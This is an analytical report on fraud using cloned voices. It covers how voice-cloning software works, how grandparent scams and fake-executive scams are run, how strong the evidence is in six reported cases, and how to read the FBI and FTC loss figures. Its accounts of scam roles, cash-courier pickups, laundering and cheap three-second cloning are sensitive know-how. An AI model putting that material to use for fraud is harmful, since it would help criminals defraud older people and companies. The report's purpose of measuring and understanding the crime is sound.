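# Measuring losses from cloned-voice fraud and judging the defenses against it

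## How fraud with a cloned voice works

Cloned-voice fraud is a form of impersonation fraud, in which a criminal poses as a person or organization the victim trusts. The criminal speaks in a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that software generates from a recording of a particular person to imitate them. A cloned voice is one kind of deepfake, which is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The targets include grandparents, company finance staff and banks' phone systems.

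Criminals impersonated people by phone long before voice-cloning software existed, and they still often use their own voices. This makes the losses caused by cloned voices hard to measure, because a victim who lost money in a call with a synthetic voice might have lost it anyway to a competent human impersonator.

### Making a clone

Until the late 2010s, copying a voice took a large archive of one speaker's recordings, and the result usually sounded stitched together or muffled. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the systems that replaced this method. They use a neural network that has learned how speech works from recordings of many speakers, so it needs only a small sample to copy a new voice.

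A voice-cloning system usually has three parts. A speaker encoder turns a voice sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about the voice. An acoustic model takes the embedding and the text the user types, and predicts how the text would sound in that voice. The prediction is either a spectrogram (a map of the sound's energy at each frequency over time) or a sequence of compressed audio codes. A vocoder then turns the prediction into a sound wave.

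A criminal who wants to speak live on the call can use voice conversion instead. The software separates the words and pitch of his speech from the sound of his voice, then rebuilds the speech with the target's embedding. This lets him plead, interrupt and answer questions. The delay is short enough for a phone call. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a system that ran on a single core of a server processor with a total lag of about 0.21 seconds. The system in *Zero-VC* (2026) needed 0.063 seconds of computing for each second of speech, also without a graphics card.

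Cloning a voice now takes very little audio or money. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) introduced a model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech. It was trained on more than five million hours of other people's speech, and anyone can download it for free. ElevenLabs, a paid service, sets a minimum of ten seconds in its *Instant Voice Cloning* guide and recommends one to two minutes of clean audio; going beyond three minutes barely helps. ElevenLabs includes the feature in a plan that costs $6 a month, with the first month at $1. Users must confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice.

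Reports differ on how convincing cloned voices are. Fortune (2025) published a claim that cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", with a few seconds of audio enough to produce natural emotion, pauses and breathing. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found clones from the Qwen model less convincing. They gave three listeners pairs of clips, one from a real meeting and one a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. The listeners chose the clone in 36% of rounds when the model worked from a speaker embedding alone and in 27% when it worked from the recording plus a transcript. A perfect clone would be chosen about 50% of the time. None of the three older open systems in the test scored above 9%.

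The systems matched pitch and timing worst on acted emotional dialogue, because a short sample carries little information about either. This is a problem for a criminal who wants to imitate a terrified grandson but only has a clip of him reviewing headphones. ElevenLabs gives its customers a similar warning, since its software copies the performance in the sample along with the voice. Still, the listening test was stricter than a real scam call, in which a victim under stress hears one voice over a phone line and has no genuine clip to compare it with.

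### One distress call, from the list to the laundering

In a distress call, also called a grandparent scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in an emergency and asks for money. Court cases show in some detail how the scam is carried out.

The fraud starts with a list of targets. When Canadian police searched a call centre in Quebec in June 2024, they found call lists on one suspect's desk with the names, addresses, phone numbers, ages and annual incomes of older Americans, according to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment*. Cloning doesn't help the caller build such a list, and it adds work. A caller without a clone can stay vague and let the victim supply a name, but a caller who uses one must first find out who the target's grandchildren are and get a recording of one of them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggests in *Examples of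 Family Emergency Scams* that the recording may come from content the relative posted online.

The caller then gives a pretext, usually a car crash and an arrest. *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes how a ring in the Dominican Republic divided the work. An "opener" phoned the victim and posed as the grandchild, following a script. A "closer" then phoned as the grandchild's lawyer and named the sum. A cloned voice helps only the opener, because the victim knows how the grandchild sounds but not how the lawyer should sound. The clone is therefore used for perhaps the first minute or two, and a plausible stranger carries out the rest of the fraud. The closer also presses the victim to hurry and to tell no one, which are standard features in the FTC's account. Criminals can also fake the number on the phone's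 display, which requires no voice cloning. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) recounts a July 2025 call in which this happened.

Victims in the Dominican case paid mostly in cash, and a synthetic voice had no role in collecting or laundering it. The callers told victims to hand their packages to rideshare drivers, whom "runners" had ordered to the house. The drivers, unaware of the contents, delivered the packages to the runners nearby. Often the ring called back for more, sometimes two or three times, claiming a mix-up or that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. The callers might use the clone again, though by then the victim already believed the story. According to the Justice Department's account when operators of the ring pleaded guilty, the runners deposited the cash in bank accounts in the names of supposed businesses or carried it to contacts in New York, and a launderer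 supplied cash to the operators.

The Dominican ring took more than $5 million from over 400 people with an average age of 84, or roughly $12,500 per victim. The prosecutors describe human openers reading scripts and mention no AI, so the case shows that the fraud can pay well without a cloned voice. A separate group of call centres around Montreal allegedly took over $21 million from people in more than 40 US states between 2021 and 2024, according to ICE's *25 Canadian nationals connected to nationwide multi-million dollar “grandparent scam”*.

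Synthetic speech may help scammers more by replacing human callers than by making calls more convincing. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults who had heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. Up to 36% said they would or might comply with a caller posing as a relative in distress, compared with 16.5% across all five types of scam. They concluded that the main danger today is cheap automation, because scam calls made by people earning US wages lose money, while some AI callers make a profit.

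That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed takings. *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) bases its calculation on a human caller who costs $34.55 an hour, makes twelve attempts in that time and gets $450 from each payer. It puts the share of people persuaded at 16.5%, but only 0.6% of those people pay, which works out to one payer about every 84 hours. If each payer instead yielded $12,500, the Dominican ring's figure per victim, the same caller would bring in nearly $150 an hour before costs. A prosecuted ring is probably more successful than most, but relying on human callers does not seem to limit this kind of fraud much. The case for automation is stronger where each victim yields little.

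### Other uses of a cloned voice

Distress calls are spreading beyond grandparents. Criminals now pose as a wider range of relatives and friends, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* article on the bureau's 2025 figures. The other uses of cloned voices vary considerably in how much they depend on the clone.

- **Fake executives.** The criminal poses as a company's boss and orders an employee to pay. This is often part of business email compromise, in which a fraudster gets a firm to pay by posing as its executive, employee or supplier, and a call backs up the emails. Executives speak in public, so recordings are easy to find. A variant seeks access instead of a payment: JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) describes callers who imitate trusted contacts to get employees to open up internal systems.
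- **Fake officials.** A clone helps when the target knows the official's voice, as a politician's colleagues would. The far more common caller who claims to be from the tax office can use any voice he likes.
- **Celebrity voices in investment advertisements.** Nobody has to hold a conversation here, and one clone can reach millions of people. The money then goes missing through a fake trading platform, so the loss normally counts as investment fraud. AARP, the US association for older people, lists deepfakes in investment schemes beside cloned family voices as the examples of AI-related losses.
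- **Fake job candidates.** An applicant for remote work disguises his voice, and often his face, to get a salary or a way into the firm's systems. If he borrows no particular person's voice, this is synthetic speech without cloning.
- **Voice login.** Some banks identify callers by their voices, so here the clone has to convince software. Researchers already grade clones with speaker-verification systems, as *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) explains. Developers who chase a better score are therefore also getting better at something close to what a voice login checks.

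### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

Most of these uses end with the victim making the payment, but an attack on voice login typically ends with the criminal making it. Banks count the two separately. In unauthorised fraud, as Which? explains in *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, scammers carry out transactions without the customer's consent. In authorised fraud, which British statistics call authorised push payment fraud, they trick the customer into agreeing to the payment.

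Some cases are hard to classify. Open Banking (2026), the British body for payments through linked bank accounts, relays firms' reports of newer scams in which it is unclear when the victim lost control of the account. Cash payments are also hard to classify, because when a grandmother withdraws $9,000 and gives it to a courier, her bank sees a customer taking out her own money.

Fraud figures depend on which kinds of fraud they include. Payment Expert (2026), citing data from the trade body UK Finance, reports British losses of £703.4 million to unauthorised fraud and £576.4 million to authorised fraud. It adds that the industry prevented another £1.68 billion, or 70p in every £1 of attempted fraud. The 70p figure is correct only if authorised losses are excluded, and including them lowers it to 57p.

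### What there is to count

In a hypothetical case, a criminal clones a young man's voice and calls four of his relatives. Two hang up. An uncle tries to transfer $5,000, but his bank blocks it. The grandmother gives $9,000 in cash to a courier and transfers another $6,000 the next day. Her bank recovers $4,000 of the transfer. She reports everything to the FBI and writes that the voice must have been AI.

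| What one counts | Figure | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4 | Every call counts, including those that failed |
| Attempted loss | $20,000 | The grandmother's $15,000 plus the uncle's blocked $5,000 |
| Victims | 1 | Only the grandmother lost money |
| Gross loss | $15,000 | Everything she handed over, before recovery |
| Authorised transfers | $6,000 | The bank has no record of the cash as fraud |
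| Loss after recovery | $11,000 | Gross loss less the $4,000 that came back |
| Reported loss | $15,000 | Zero if she is too ashamed to tell anyone |
| AI-attributed loss | $15,000 | Zero if her complaint leaves out AI |
| Added loss | $6,000 | Assumes a 60% chance that she would have paid a human actor just as much |

AI-attributed loss is the part of reported loss in complaints that mention AI, whether or not anyone confirmed its use. The FBI uses roughly this definition. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists "AI Related" as a descriptor, a label added to the crime type, and PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the complaints with that label as those that contained references to AI. The grandmother's loss would count if her complaint said she thought the voice was AI-generated, even if she was wrong.

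Added loss is the loss that would not have occurred if the criminal had lacked a synthetic voice. It is the number that matters for judging the technology, and the only one in the table that can't be found in records, because it depends on how a call without the synthetic voice would have gone. For this family, the added loss is probably either $15,000 or nothing. The $6,000 is an average of the two, weighted by a made-up probability.

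For a whole country the same idea becomes a difference between two products:

Added loss = (N₁ × p₁ × m₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × m₀)

N is the number of attempts, p is the share that end in a payment, and m is the average payment. The subscript 1 refers to the world with cloned voices, and 0 to the same world without them. Automation would raise N, and a familiar voice would raise p. If a ring replaces the people who open its calls with clones but takes the same money from the same number of victims, AI-attributed loss can rise by millions while added loss stays at zero.

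## Establishing whether a reported case involved a synthetic voice

Totals for AI-attributed loss add up single cases, and in each one somebody had to decide that the voice was synthetic. Often that person was the victim, or a journalist with no recording of the call. To judge a case, a reader needs to know who first claimed that software made the voice, and how they could have known. The answers fall into four grades:

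- Grade A: someone recovered a recording of the call, and a specialist examined it for signs of synthesis.
- Grade B: investigators, prosecutors or the defrauded firm confirmed on the record that the voice was synthetic.
- Grade C: the victim recognised the voice, the real person had not called, and someone inferred a clone from that.
- Grade D: a vendor, a headline or an unnamed source asserted it.

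The grade rates only the evidence that the voice was synthetic, so a case with a documented loss and a conviction can still get a D. Grade A is rare, partly because most people don't record their phone calls, and none of the six cases below qualifies for it based on public evidence.

### Six cases

An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email from someone claiming to be its chief financial officer and then joined a video conference, according to the law firm Stewarts. He made 15 transfers. By the time police heard of the case on 29 January 2024, HK$200 million (US$26 million) was gone (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). An Arup spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that "fake voices and images were used", which makes this case a B. It is less clear how many of the people on the call were fake. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed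 as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that police described digital recreations of company staff, while Stewarts mentions only one, of the chief financial officer. Because the employee also saw a fake face, nobody can say how much the voice alone contributed.

The best-documented case of 2026 appears in a New York indictment that prosecutors unsealed on 5 November. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses three men of taking more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026 by posing as chief executives and as lawyers at large firms. They allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's "voice or image" on calls, then sent the employee to the supposed lawyers, who said which account to pay. This case is also a B because prosecutors have made the claim in a formal charge but have not yet proved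 it.

The $129 million cannot all be attributed to voice cloning, because "voice or image" leaves open which victims heard a clone. In announcing the charges, prosecutors named no tool and did not explain how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). They itemized losses for six victims, totaling about $31.9 million. One defendant, Jacob Soall, mainly played the lawyers himself from a handwritten script, whether in his own voice or through software. At least one approach began in writing. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an employee of a New York investment firm who got a message from the supposed chief executive in October 2024, was told to contact the supposed lawyer, and authorized a $2.85 million transfer, which the firm's operations department stopped. CaraComp, a face-recognition vendor,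 nevertheless titled its article *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026) and attributed the whole $129 million to a "voice clone scam". If that headline were the only evidence, the case would be graded D.

In Italy in February 2025, callers posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked wealthy businesspeople for money to free journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. Only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, appears to have paid, in two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. At first, ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reported only that an AI voice was "allegedly" used. Three days later police froze the money in a Dutch account. Officials then spoke of an AI scam, StratNews Global reported, and The Truth International quoted Crosetto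 as writing on X about "my falsified voice and name". Investigators later identified two Dutch suspects, according to ANSA (2025). Crosetto knows that he didn't make the calls, but without a recording he can't know whether the voice came from software or a talented mimic. The case rates a B because of the officials' statements, but they are weak evidence.

A year later Paolo Molesini, chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive of its parent, Intesa Sanpaolo. A supposed law-firm partner then called, and the bank sent €95 million abroad. The claim that the callers cloned the lawyer's voice comes from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026); both banks declined to comment. A reader can't tell whether the sources saw evidence or are repeating what they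 heard, so the case gets a D. The evidence is still much stronger than CaraComp's headline, which is also a D, and on-the-record confirmation from one prosecutor could raise the grade to a B.

Even if the sources are right, the clone may not have mattered much at Fideuram. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) retells the fraud from a Milan court's seizure decree. In that account, the message's familiar tone and references convinced Molesini. The criminals then sent him a forged power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. They also sent a fake message to the bank's head of finance. If Molesini had never spoken to the real lawyer, any confident voice would have convinced him.

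The two remaining cases are Cs. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, of Dover, Florida, got a call from a sobbing young woman who sounded like her daughter and said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. "It was her crying voice, she was hysterical," Brightwell recalled in FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. She gave a driver $15,000 in cash. The callers then demanded $46,000 more, and her grandson got the real daughter on the phone, according to The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell*. The family suspects that the scammers took the voice from the daughter's social media videos. In Kolkata, a 67-year-old man transferred Rs 95,990 to a caller who sounded like an acquaintance named Ajoy and said a relative was in hospital. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) presents this as voice cloning, but the evidence it gives is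 that the voice was familiar and that Ajoy had not called.

| Case | Date | Sum | Channel | Evidence of a synthetic voice | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | January 2024 | HK$200 million | Email, video conference | Company statement | No arrests when Stewarts wrote | B |
| New York indictment | July 2024 to February 2026 | Over $129 million (alleged) | Messages, phone and video calls | Prosecutors' charge, method not given | Three arrests, extradition pending | B |
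| Crosetto | February 2025 | Nearly €1 million | Phone | Officials' description, minister's statement | Money frozen, two suspects | B (thin) |
| Brightwell | July 2025 | $15,000 | Phone, cash by courier | Victim recognised the voice | Family told the sheriff's office | C |
| Kolkata | Reported August 2026 | Rs 95,990 | Phone, transfer | Victim recognised the voice | Real acquaintance denied calling | C |
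| Fideuram | February 2026 | €95 million | WhatsApp, phone, forged papers | Two unnamed sources | About €39.5 million missing, per Williams | D |

It is best to grade a case from its earliest source, because writers tend to state the claim of synthesis with more certainty as they repeat it. Reuters' sources said that the callers at Fideuram used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice, which would fit a criminal speaking live through voice-conversion software. Three days later, TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*, citing the same sources, reported "no humans behind the call". Similarly, Brightwell's family only suspected how the scammers got the voice, but SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) states as fact that the crying "had been synthesised from a fragment of audio".

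### Why recognising the voice proves little

Distress calls deceived people long before criminals could clone a voice, and the Dominican ring's human openers deceived victims without a cloned voice. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Summer Scams Series* repeats an FTC warning that scammers use AI to "enhance" a version of the grandparent scam, which implies that the scam already worked without AI.

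Several things help a human actor pass as a relative without a synthetic voice. Sobbing distorts pitch and breaks up speech, which makes a stranger harder to tell from the victim's daughter. A phone line removes some of the remaining differences between their voices. If the victim supplies the name herself, she then expects to hear that person. The caller's story can also explain anything odd. Brightwell's caller accounted for the unfamiliar number by saying that the authorities had confiscated her phone.

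There is also a selection effect. People who don't recognise the voice mostly hang up, so most of those who pay will say that they did recognise it, whoever was speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of successful distress calls use a clone. Afterwards 95% of the victims who heard a clone call the voice unmistakable, and so do 80% of those who heard an actor. The chance that a victim who calls the voice unmistakable really heard a clone is then:

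(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

Her testimony raises the probability from 20% to 23%. If actors left only 10% of their victims so certain, rather than 80%, it would raise the probability to 70%. The 10% figure is more plausible for a long, calm conversation than for a minute of crying. In that respect the Kolkata case may be slightly stronger than Brightwell's, since nothing in Seth's account suggests that the caller was in tears. But a man knows an acquaintance's voice less well than a mother knows her daughter's.

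Investigators can make the same inference as victims. In October 2026, police said that scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). A sheriff's colleagues know how he sounds, but if they had no other evidence, they were in the same position as Brightwell. A police statement based only on recognizing the voice should get a C.

### Clones that nobody notices

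The opposite error is failing to recognize a cloned voice. According to SmarterArticles, most victims of cloned-voice calls never learn that a machine was involved, so it treats the FBI's total of $893 million for AI-related complaints as a floor. But the total isn't necessarily a floor, because victims who wrongly blame AI inflate it.

Victims probably blame AI too often for distress calls and too rarely for corporate frauds. A mother finds out within hours that her daughter never called, and after years of news stories about voice cloning, she may think of AI at once. An employee who gets a call from someone posing as a lawyer he has never heard speak has little reason to suspect a clone, and his firm may report an ordinary case of business email compromise. As more people hear about cloning, more victims will blame it, even if criminals don't change their methods.

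### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, are public collections of AI-related harm that could be used to look for a trend. Entries in both are based on press reports, and Brightwell's loss appears in each, so adding their counts together would count her twice.

The AI Incident Database bases its *Sharon Brightwell* entry on a single report by WFLA, a local television station. The entry describes the voice as "purportedly" cloned and the fraud as "alleged". News reports disagree even on which number the call came from. The WFLA story, which the database keeps as *Report 6237*, says the number looked like Brightwell's daughter's, while FOX 13 says it was a different number.

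The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), groups several articles and lists the voice as cloned because an article "explicitly states" that it was. More articles don't mean more evidence here, since outlets borrow from each other. For example, The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* relies on what Brightwell told WFLA.

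The OECD monitor also has entries that are not single events. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US* covers an article about a general trend, with hundreds of millions of dollars in losses reported by the FBI and FTC. The summary and the reasons for calling it an "AI Incident" are both labeled "AI generated". One woman's $15,000 loss and a country's losses thus count as one incident each. Counting incidents is just as awkward for the New York indictment. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies, but a database that works from news stories could reasonably file the whole scheme as one incident. The AI Incident Database also has a "variant" label for incidents similar to a known case, so its count depends partly on how editors classify new distress calls.

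For these reasons, growth in the number of entries is not a growth rate of crime. Leaving aside duplicates and false attributions, the count is roughly a product:

Entries = cloned-voice frauds × share that reach the press × share of those that the press links to AI × share of those that the database picks up

If the number of frauds stays flat while each of the three shares rises by half, the number of entries more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). The number of entries could also fall while the crime spreads, because a local station that ran Brightwell's story may not run the twentieth similar story. The databases are more useful as an index than as a count, because each entry leads to a news report that a reader can use to look for the person who first said the voice was synthetic.

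## Counting losses from complaints to the authorities

Victims who complain to the authorities state how much they lost, so complaints can give a closer estimate of the national total than news reports can. In the United States, victims of online crime can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes annual totals. Its report on 2025 was the first to count losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

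The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893.3 million. The complaints were 2.2% of the total of 1,008,597, and the losses were 4.3% of the $20.877 billion reported. The totals include complaints from more than 200 countries and almost $1.6 billion in foreign losses.

### What the AI label means

The FBI uses the "AI Related" descriptor "for tracking purposes only", and a complaint only has to mention AI to receive it. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign each one a crime type and an adjusted loss, but the descriptor's definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* therefore wrongly describes the investment losses under this label as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

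The label also covers far more than cloned voices. The FBI describes criminals who use chat generators to write emails in a chief executive's style, invent social media profiles, and hold thousands of slightly different conversations with potential investors. It also mentions fake videos and cloned voices, but doesn't split the $893.3 million by medium.

A complaint may qualify even when the criminal used no AI. Suppose a man loses $50,000 to a website that promises him profits from an "AI trading bot". The bot doesn't exist and a person wrote every message he received, but his complaint mentions AI. The FBI doesn't say whether its analysts remove such cases. They could matter a lot, because most of the money under the label went to fake investments.

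### Where the $893 million went

The last column in this table shows what share of the losses from all complaints about each crime type came from complaints that mention AI.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related loss | Share of all AI-related loss | Share of the crime type's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 71% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
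| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 18 other types | 3,886 | $56.4 million | 6.3% | 1.9% |
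| In no row of the FBI's table | 8,868 | $94.8 million | 10.6% | – |

The average loss is about $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints, mostly because more of the AI-related ones involve investment fraud. Victims of investment fraud lose very large sums, and it makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. The FBI's data therefore give little reason to think that AI makes a given type of fraud much more expensive for its victims.

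Complainants aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and reported losing $352.5 million, or 39% of the total. These losses aren't evidence of distress calls in particular, because people over 60 also lost more than $3.5 billion to investment fraud of all kinds.

The FBI's figure for distress scams is the most relevant to cloned voices, but also the hardest to interpret. The FBI files these scams under confidence and romance fraud. After explaining that voice cloning can mimic a loved one in distress, it adds: "Victims claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams." This may be the distress-call share of the $19 million. But the FBI explicitly ties its romance, employment and investment figures to AI, and it doesn't do so here. The $5 million could therefore cover every distress call in the complaints, whether or not the victim suspected a clone. iTnews assumed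 that all of it involved cloned voices.

Five million dollars is a small sum on either reading. The Dominican ring took about as much from some 400 people without any reported use of AI. The call centers around Montreal allegedly took $21 million between 2021 and 2024, or at least $5 million a year. If the FBI's figure covers all distress calls, a single group could account for a full year's total, which would mean that most victims complain elsewhere or not at all. That is quite possible, since someone who has given cash to a courier may not think of reporting it on a website for internet crime. Brightwell's family, for example, went to the sheriff.

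The employment fraud figure of almost $13 million is also easy to misread. The FBI introduces it by describing fake job applicants who disguise their voices, but says that this scheme causes little direct loss. The FBI's definition of employment fraud covers people who believe they have a legitimate job and lose money during it. Job seekers therefore probably lost most of the $13 million, and cloned voices may not have been involved.

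### The missing $95 million

Each complaint has only one crime type, so the rows in the FBI's table of AI-related complaints should add up to the headline total. But they add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves out 40% of the complaints and 11% of the losses in that total.

The report as a whole has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its crime types cover 768,452 complaints, or 76% of the total, and about 97% of the losses. The appendices don't explain either gap. Since analysts review complaints only "as appropriate", some complaints may never have received a crime type. But the FBI says that a descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, so every complaint with an AI label should have one.

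The cryptocurrency figures may explain most of the missing $94.8 million. In its chapter on AI, the FBI counts 7,623 complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $658.7 million. In its chapter on cryptocurrency, it counts 8,712 such complaints, with losses of $741.6 million. The difference in losses is $82.9 million. Perhaps the FBI drew the tables in the AI chapter from a smaller set of complaints than the headline total, and most of the money it left out had been paid in cryptocurrency. If so, little of the missing money is likely to come from distress calls, which in the Dominican case mostly led to cash payments.

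### How much of it could be voice

The FBI's figures can't show how much of the AI-attributed loss involved a cloned voice, but they do set limits on the amount, which depend on the assumptions used.

| Limit | Sum | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum | $0 | Only losses with a confirmed clone count, and the FBI confirms none |
| Lower bound | About $5 million | The distress figure covers only complaints that mention AI, and every one of those callers used a clone |
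| Narrow upper bound | About $59 million | Criminals used a clone in every AI-related case of business email compromise, confidence and romance fraud, government impersonation and extortion, and in no other case |
| Wide upper bound | About $261 million | Criminals used a clone in every AI-related case outside investment fraud, including those behind the missing $94.8 million |
| Ceiling | $893 million | Criminals used a clone in every AI-related case, including investment fraud |

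The range from $5 million to $59 million is the most useful for calls in which the victim hears a cloned voice. The four crime types in the narrow upper bound are those in which it helps to sound like a particular person, such as a chief executive, a grandson, a senior official or a supposed kidnapping victim. A caller who claims to be from Microsoft's help desk doesn't need to imitate anyone. The narrow bound could still be too low if some of the missing money, or some of the money in the other rows, was lost to cloned-voice calls, a possibility the wide bound covers.

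Reported losses from cloned-voice fraud are probably well below $59 million, because the four crime types also include many uses of AI that involve no audio. In business email compromise, the FBI mentions AI-written emails before voice. In romance fraud, it describes AI-made profiles and scripts. Extortion has the second-highest number of AI-related complaints but an average loss of under $1,700, and many of those cases may involve fake images. Even the full $59 million is only 0.3% of all losses in the FBI's report.

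This range has to exclude investment fraud, because the data don't narrow down how much of those losses involved cloned voices. The FBI says fraudsters use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives to promote fake investments. Victims drawn in by a cloned voice in an advertisement might have lost $10 million or $400 million in total. They usually go on from the advertisement to weeks of text messages and a fake trading platform, so it would be hard to tell what the voice contributed even with every complaint at hand.

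All these limits apply only to AI-attributed loss, not to what criminals actually took with cloned voices, and still less to added loss. If every distress caller behind the $5 million used a clone, but 60% of the money would have gone to a human actor anyway, as in the invented family case, the added loss would be $2 million.

### The FTC's count of imposter scams

The FTC collects consumer complaints and has a category for imposter scams, but it doesn't separate those that involve AI. In 2025, people filed more than 1 million reports of imposter scams and reported losing $3.5 billion to them. About four in five of those reports involved no loss, according to Quartz (2026).

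The $3.5 billion includes nearly $1 billion lost to people posing as businesses and about $920 million lost to people posing as the government. The remaining $1.6 billion or so was lost to romance scams, tech support scams, and people posing as relatives or friends.

Most of this fraud doesn't depend on a familiar voice. The FTC says some of the costliest cases start with a fake security alert, often from a bank. Many cases involve no voice at all. Reports of government impersonation rose 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls.

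The FBI's data allow a rough guess at how much of the FTC's $3.5 billion is AI-attributed. Complaints that mention AI account for 0.9% of the losses reported to the FBI for government impersonation and 2.0% of those for confidence and romance fraud. Applying these shares to the FTC's figure gives between $31 million and $72 million. This assumes that people mention AI as often in complaints to the FTC as in complaints to the FBI, and the result again includes text and images as well as voice.

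The subcategory for family and friend imposters is a better place to look for distress calls. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) lists 34,377 such reports in 2024, about 4% of all imposter reports. It gives no loss for them, but a separate FTC report (2025) provides a limit for older adults by ranking the ten types of fraud that cost people aged 60 and over the most in 2024. Job scams came tenth with $33 million, and family and friend imposters were not on the list, so older adults must have reported losing less than $33 million to them. The true total for this age group is higher, because only about 45% of fraud reports gave an age. But the limit covers every family and friend imposter scam, including those by text message and those in which the caller used his own voice.

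According to the same report, when older people lost money to a fraud that began with a phone call, 40% of cases involved someone posing as a business, 23% someone posing as the government, and 15% a fake prize or lottery. The remaining cases include callers posing as relatives and every other kind of phone fraud, although some reports fall into more than one category.

Adding the FBI's and the FTC's totals would count some complaints twice, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints. The agencies also treat large losses differently. The FTC's data book counts only losses between $1 and $999,999, so if a company sends $2 million to a fake executive, the report is counted but the loss is not. The FTC's figures are therefore more useful for measuring families' losses than companies' losses.

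### Errors in both directions

All these totals are too low because many victims never report the fraud. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* called reported losses just a fraction of actual ones. Underreporting affects the dollar amounts more than the shares. If victims who suspect AI are as likely to complain as other victims, the 4.3% share still holds even though the $893 million is too low.

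When victims don't notice that AI was used, both the recorded amounts and the shares of losses involving AI are too low. The FBI argues that because total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". SecureWorld, like SmarterArticles, treats the $893 million as a floor. Comparing total investment losses with those reported as involving AI doesn't support either claim. The other $8 billion came from complaints that don't mention AI, as would also happen if the criminals hadn't used it. Some of them surely did, but the total of those losses can't show how many.

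The evidence of undercounting is stronger for companies. If the defendants in the New York case took the alleged $129 million at a steady rate, they took about $77 million of it in 2025. The FBI's figure for losses from all AI-related business email compromise that year is $30.3 million, and only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mention AI. Some of the victim companies may have been abroad or gone straight to investigators, and part of the $129 million may have had nothing to do with AI. Still, several of the companies probably filed a complaint about a fraudulent transfer without mentioning AI, or filed none at all.

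Victims who wrongly blame AI push the figures up, and this matters most for distress calls. In the invented example about testimony, a victim who called the voice unmistakable had a 23% chance of having heard a clone. If that held for everyone who reported part of the $5 million, and they all lost similar amounts, clones would account for only about $1.2 million. Actual losses could therefore be below the $5 million lower bound.

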